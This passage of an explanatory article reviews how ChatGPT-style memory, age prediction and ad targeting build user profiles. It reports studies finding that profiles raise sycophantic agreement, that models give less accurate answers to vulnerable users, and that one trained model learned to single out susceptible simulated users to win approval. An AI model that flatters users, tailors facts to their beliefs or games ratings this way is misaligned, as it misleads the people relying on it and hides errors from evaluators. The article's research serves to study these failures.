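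OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that its age prediction isn't perfect but gives no error rate. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that could mean some 12 million minors treated as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were mistakenly given the version for teenagers.

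Even a low error rate among adults could affect many people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors and that the system flags 88 of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 900 adults, 45 adults will be placed in the version for teenagers, where they will make up about a third of users. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then flag more adults too.

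Adults whom ChatGPT treats as minors can verify their age with a selfie or a government ID through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. These checks can reveal adults who were misclassified, but a 16-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to report the mistake. Counting successful appeals would therefore miss most cases of minors being treated as adults, which age prediction is meant to prevent.

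### Conversations and advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that users of the Free and Go plans may see ads chosen partly by what they are discussing. The choice can also depend on past chats, memories and how the user responded to earlier ads, but only if personalisation is on. With personalisation off, OpenAI can still use the current chat and, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, general location and device type.

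OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, and never see chats or memories. It also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it doesn't show them near conversations about health or politics, or to accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. Personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads and posts on services such as Facebook and Instagram in most regions.

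ChatGPT's controls differ for each kind of information:

| Information | What users can see | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary, and sources for a personalised answer | Correct, dismiss or delete details |
| Age category | Under 18, or 18 and over | Verify their age, if available, or object by email |
| Ad data | Past ads, topics, and why an ad appeared | Delete the data, or turn off personalisation or the use of past chats |

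Deleting ad data doesn't delete the chats. This list also leaves out guesses the model forms internally, like those shown on Chen and colleagues' dashboard, so a user might clear every saved memory and still get answers that depend on what the model guessed from the latest message.

### Whether a profile is true and whether the user accepts it

These controls let users say what they think of a profile, but users may dislike a profile that is accurate. The bakery owner might delete an accurate note that they have little training in finance because it embarrasses them. They might keep a false note that they are good with numbers because it flatters them or because they never noticed it.

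Researchers need evidence such as a birth certificate or an employment record to test whether a profile is true. A user's acceptance of the profile is another user judgement, like a thumbs-up, and users can approve of mistakes in a profile just as they can in an answer. For tastes and wishes, such as whether someone likes the band Nirvana, asking the user is nearly as good as checking the facts, because the user usually knows best.

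Deletions are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 saved memories are false. Users delete 30 of these, along with 45 true ones that they don't want ChatGPT to keep. The deletion rate is 7.5 per cent, although 10 per cent of the memories are false. A company that treated every deletion as a correction would be wrong about 60 per cent of them.

Users in the two audits weren't asked whether the memories ChatGPT had saved about them were true or welcome, so the audits can't show how often people would reject those memories. Chen and colleagues did compare the model's guesses with participants' reports and record how participants felt about the guesses, but only for 19 people. In a larger study, researchers could show people a sample of their saved memories and ask separately whether each was true when ChatGPT saved it, whether it is still true, and whether they want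 ChatGPT to use it. The researchers could check some answers about facts such as age or occupation against documents.

### Profiling in European law

Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's health, economic situation, interests, behaviour or location. Inferring a user's income from their messages fits this definition, and predicting their age probably does too, because the list of examples is not exhaustive. Storing "I'm vegetarian" at the user's request still processes personal data, but it doesn't obviously evaluate the person.

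The definition doesn't prohibit profiling, but a company needs a legal basis for it, must tell people how it uses their data, and must give them a copy on request. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right of access to get their chat histories. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health information, for which companies often need explicit consent.

Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. That case did not concern a chatbot, and it is debatable whether a chatbot moving an adult to its version for teenagers has a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply.

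The GDPR also separates the accuracy of a profile from whether the person accepts being profiled. People can have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16, and under Article 21 they can object to some kinds of profiling even if every detail is correct. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop.

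## What a user profile does to answers and to ratings

A profile that is accurate and accepted by the user doesn't guarantee better answers. If the profile shows that the bakery owner has little training in finance, the assistant could explain compound growth more slowly. If it also includes the owner's belief that the growth rate is 20 per cent, the assistant could agree with that figure. Either response might please the owner, but only the explanation would help with the loan application.

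### Benchmarks of personalised answers

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out what a user likes. It uses 1,000 invented people with more than 20,000 preferences, most of which come out only in passing, as when someone asks for help with an email that reveals their eating habits. When that person later asks a question, the model has to choose which of four answers suits them or write its own. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, were right about 37 to 48 per cent of the time, while guessing would get 25 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. After reinforcement learning on similar data, the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 53 per cent, or 55 per cent when it kept a running summary of about 2,000 tokens instead of the whole history.

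GPT-5 generated and checked the data, and three copies of a GPT-5 model graded the free-text answers. No real user rated any of the answers. The benchmark defines the correct answer as the one that fits the user's preference, so it can't show whether the user would have liked an untailored answer just as much. The models also did worse when the preference belonged to someone other than the user, for example when the bakery owner asks about coeliac disease for a customer.

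*PersonaMem-v3* (Taylor and Yu, 2026), a successor from Meta, builds simulated users from more than a million real, anonymised engagement histories. It also tests for over-personalisation, the use of personal information where it doesn't belong. But the histories consist mostly of implicit signals, which can show what held people's attention without showing whether they were glad to have seen it.

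### What users choose when they see both answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test. Eighty-seven people extracted a profile and recent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts and added events from the past month. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine relevant memories and one with none, and the participants chose between the two answers. The table covers three instructions for using the memories, and three models for the ordinary instruction.

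| Condition | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant (ordinary) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

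The study kept 821 judgements. If they were spread evenly over the three instructions, the small gaps in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but the preference against heavy use of memory probably isn't. The researchers also used only the 15 of each person's 100 questions for which memory changed the answer most, so the results don't cover everyday questions on which a profile makes little difference.

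Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than users did. In the 291 comparisons where users had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge with access to the memories, chose it 67.2 per cent of the time, and a publicly available reward model chose it 81.1 per cent of the time. A company that relied on either judge would conclude that memory had improved its answers, even though its users slightly preferred answers without it.

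Participants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) were more positive and preferred the personalised response in 62 per cent of comparisons. That assistant adapted how it behaved, such as when it stepped in, whether it asked before acting, and how it communicated. People may like this more than being reminded of what they said last month, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. Both recorded what users preferred, not whether the answers were accurate or useful.

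### Profiles and agreement

OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with real users' histories. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had blamed the poster in every one. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An LLM judge counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

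Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
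| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversations it came from. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy in some models, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini, so some of the effect may come from having any friendly conversation in the prompt. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may work differently.

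The students rated how closely explanations of US policy matched their political views. Giving the models their conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated closer to the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A model has to know the user to mirror their views in this way, but apparently not to approve of their conduct.

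Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate the effect of the profile from that of a longer prompt, and count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 of *PersonaMem-v2*'s invented people and gave the messages to 14 models. The table shows how much inappropriate agreement changed compared with sending the message alone.

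| Text before the user's message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then long science, maths and coding questions | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long science, maths and coding questions only | −1.45 |

The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference, so the match with the user matters. The increases are much smaller than most of those Jain and colleagues found for profiles, perhaps because the models and tasks were different. The people were synthetic and an LLM graded the answers, though it matched the majority of human graders on 92 per cent of 299 test items.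 The experiment measures how sensitive models are to a clear, complete profile. Real memories are patchier, so the experiment can't show how often memory causes sycophancy in a product.

User ratings may not correct the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded answers from Chatbot Arena and found that the winner was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4 per cent of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8 per cent and tied in the rest. The 8.6-point gap is modest, and part of it comes from claims that deserved agreement. But it was 23.4 points when the user had made a false claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by annotators in five countries, the corresponding gap was −2.3 points, so a preference for agreement isn't universal.

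### Answers that differ by group

A profile can also change an answer because of the group it places the user in. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) put short biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately, and withheld information more often, when the biography described someone less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

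Newer studies suggest that the effect depends on the task and on how the model learns who is asking. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused to give career advice, whatever the user's stated age, gender or nationality, but the warmth and framing of the advice varied.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open models complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When the user wrote "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", the models refused more often, and their answers were less similar to the Wikipedia text. When the request was in African American Vernacular English instead, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the Wikipedia text but also more negative. Similarity to Wikipedia doesn't establish accuracy. The researchers also wrote only one request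 in each dialect, so the casual wording of the African American Vernacular English request ("a quick lil' one-sentence response") may have mattered as much as the dialect.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of signalling identity, including a name, a direct statement and a chat history. Highly explicit cues produced stronger bias than implicit ones, so experiments that state the user's group directly may overstate the bias in ordinary chats. A memory feature could make ordinary chats more like those experiments, because it can turn a passing hint into a saved sentence such as "The user is a 62-year-old woman", which the model reads before every answer.

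### Two users, one factual question

Suppose a baker and a food-science student each ask an assistant whether a person with coeliac disease can eat ordinary wheat sourdough. The baker has told the assistant that long fermentation makes it safe, while the student has said that fermentation does nothing to gluten. The correct answer is no, because fermentation breaks down some of the gluten but usually leaves far more than the 20 milligrams per kilogram allowed in food labelled gluten-free in the EU.

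| Part of the answer | For the baker | For the student | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Two sentences and wording for a shelf label | How bacteria and enzymes break down proteins | Yes |
| Examples | Loaves on the counter | A laboratory test for gluten | Yes |
| Tone | Acknowledges why the belief is common | Brisk and technical | Yes |
| Facts | Unsafe; some gluten breaks down; too much remains | The same | No |
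| Stated confidence | Certain that it is unsafe | The same | No |

Both users have to learn a fact they didn't believe. The assistant could flatter either of them by leaving it out, so an evaluator should check for omissions as well as false statements. A profile may change the conclusion only when the question is about the user. For example, if the baker has a wheat allergy and asks "Can I eat this?", the allergy is evidence the assistant should use in its answer.

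To score facts and fit separately, someone who hasn't seen the profile could check each answer for the three facts in the table, while the users rate how well the detail, examples and tone suit them. Imagine these results for three versions of the assistant:

| Version | Facts right, baker | Facts right, student | Fit, baker | Fit, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
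| Adapts its manner | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 out of 5 | 4.5 out of 5 |
| Also adapts to beliefs | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The third version would rank first on users' ratings alone. Averaging the two scores as percentages would give it 75, not far behind the plain version's 80, even though it tells the baker that a dangerous food is safe. The evaluator should therefore check the facts first and compare fit only among versions that get them right. A baker who likes the verdict may also rate the tone higher, so the fairest way to compare manner is to use answers with identical facts.

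A user's profile may change a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes how to detect this by adding the same yes-or-no question to two users' conversations and comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". If the model gave "No" a probability of 95 per cent after the student's conversation and 60 per cent after the baker's, the profile would have affected its confidence even if it answered "No" to both.

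In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) score personal and factual questions separately in a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Half require the user's history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. When Llama 3.1 8B received relevant parts of the history, it answered 35.6 per cent of the personal questions correctly and 8.8 per cent of the factual ones. Accuracy on factual questions fell as the researchers added more history. The low factual score reflects these questions and this small model more than everyday use, but a single satisfaction score would have hidden the problem.

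### What a high rating means once answers differ

When an assistant gives everyone the same answer, users who know better can expose a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether sourdough is safe, 300 believe it is and 700 believe it isn't, and people approve of 90 per cent of answers that match their belief. If the assistant wrongly told everyone it was safe, and 10 per cent of the 700 approved, it would get 340 approvals, and the company would notice. If it correctly told everyone it was unsafe, and half of the 300 approved, it would get 780. If it told each person what they believed, it would get 900, including 270 for dangerous advice, and the 700 people who could have spotted the mistake would never see it. Williams and colleagues' model learned a similar strategy, singling out susceptible simulated users.

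The 900 approvals also can't be combined into a judgement of any one answer. If one group of users gives lower ratings, they may be stricter, or they may be getting colder or less accurate answers. If one assistant beats another, it may be the better model, or it may only have a longer history of its users. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each competitor a single rating, but a personalised assistant is in effect a slightly different competitor for each voter.

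Real products already give different users different answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same 13 questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the researchers asked for company recommendations through the developers' interface, with no user history, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of answers. In people's own accounts, it appeared in 35 per cent. On one medical question with four options, each option was the answer in some users' accounts. Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers chose questions on which answers already varied, and the chat products may have other settings that differ from the developers' interface.

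### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the influence of a profile only when it distorts facts. They compare the model's activations with and without the user's history and call the difference v. A probe then estimates the probability p that the history is interfering with a factual answer. If h′ is the activation with the history, the corrected activation is

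$$\tilde h = \begin{cases} h' - v & \text{if } p \ge \tau \\ h' + \gamma\,(p - 0.5)\,s & \text{if } p < \tau \end{cases}$$

When p is above the threshold τ, the correction removes the history's effect. Below τ, it moves the activation along s, a direction from personal towards factual answering, by an amount that depends on p and the strength γ. When p is below 0.5, the movement reverses and the model relies more on the history. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8 to 80.4 per cent and lowered it on personal questions only from 35.6 to 34.8 per cent. But the factual questions came from trivia collections, so the probe may have learned mainly to tell trivia from personal questions. The sourdough question mixes a fact with a personal belief, which could make it harder to classify. The researchers also tested whether the method helped people learn, but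 they used small language models in place of human learners.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tries to predict when users will want memory. Its model combines 12 features of each pair of answers, such as length, headings, and whether an answer assumes too much about the user. It predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for GPT-5.2 as a judge. However, the published percentages imply that a rule that always chose memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and never for Gemini, would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. Headings and length carried the most weight in the model, and arena voters also tend to favour them. The researchers haven't yet used the model to train an assistant. It predicts which answers users prefer, not whether they are true, as does Wang and colleagues' evaluator, which uses notes on each person's past ratings.

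Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend adding simulated users with different profiles or histories to benchmarks. When they tested ten such users on 514 knowledge questions, a single model's scores varied by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash always scored lower with a simulated user than without one. On the recommendation questions, though, simulated profiles often produced even more varied answers than real accounts did, so they still need calibrating against real users.

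Other proposals remain untested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for correction. Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories shaped an answer and having the system compare its answer with one written without history.

A company could combine that comparison with user ratings. For a random sample of factual questions, it could show some users the personalised answer and others a common answer written without a profile, then check both for accuracy. Ratings of the common answer would show how strictly different groups rate, and the accuracy checks would show whether any higher ratings for the personalised answers came with more mistakes.
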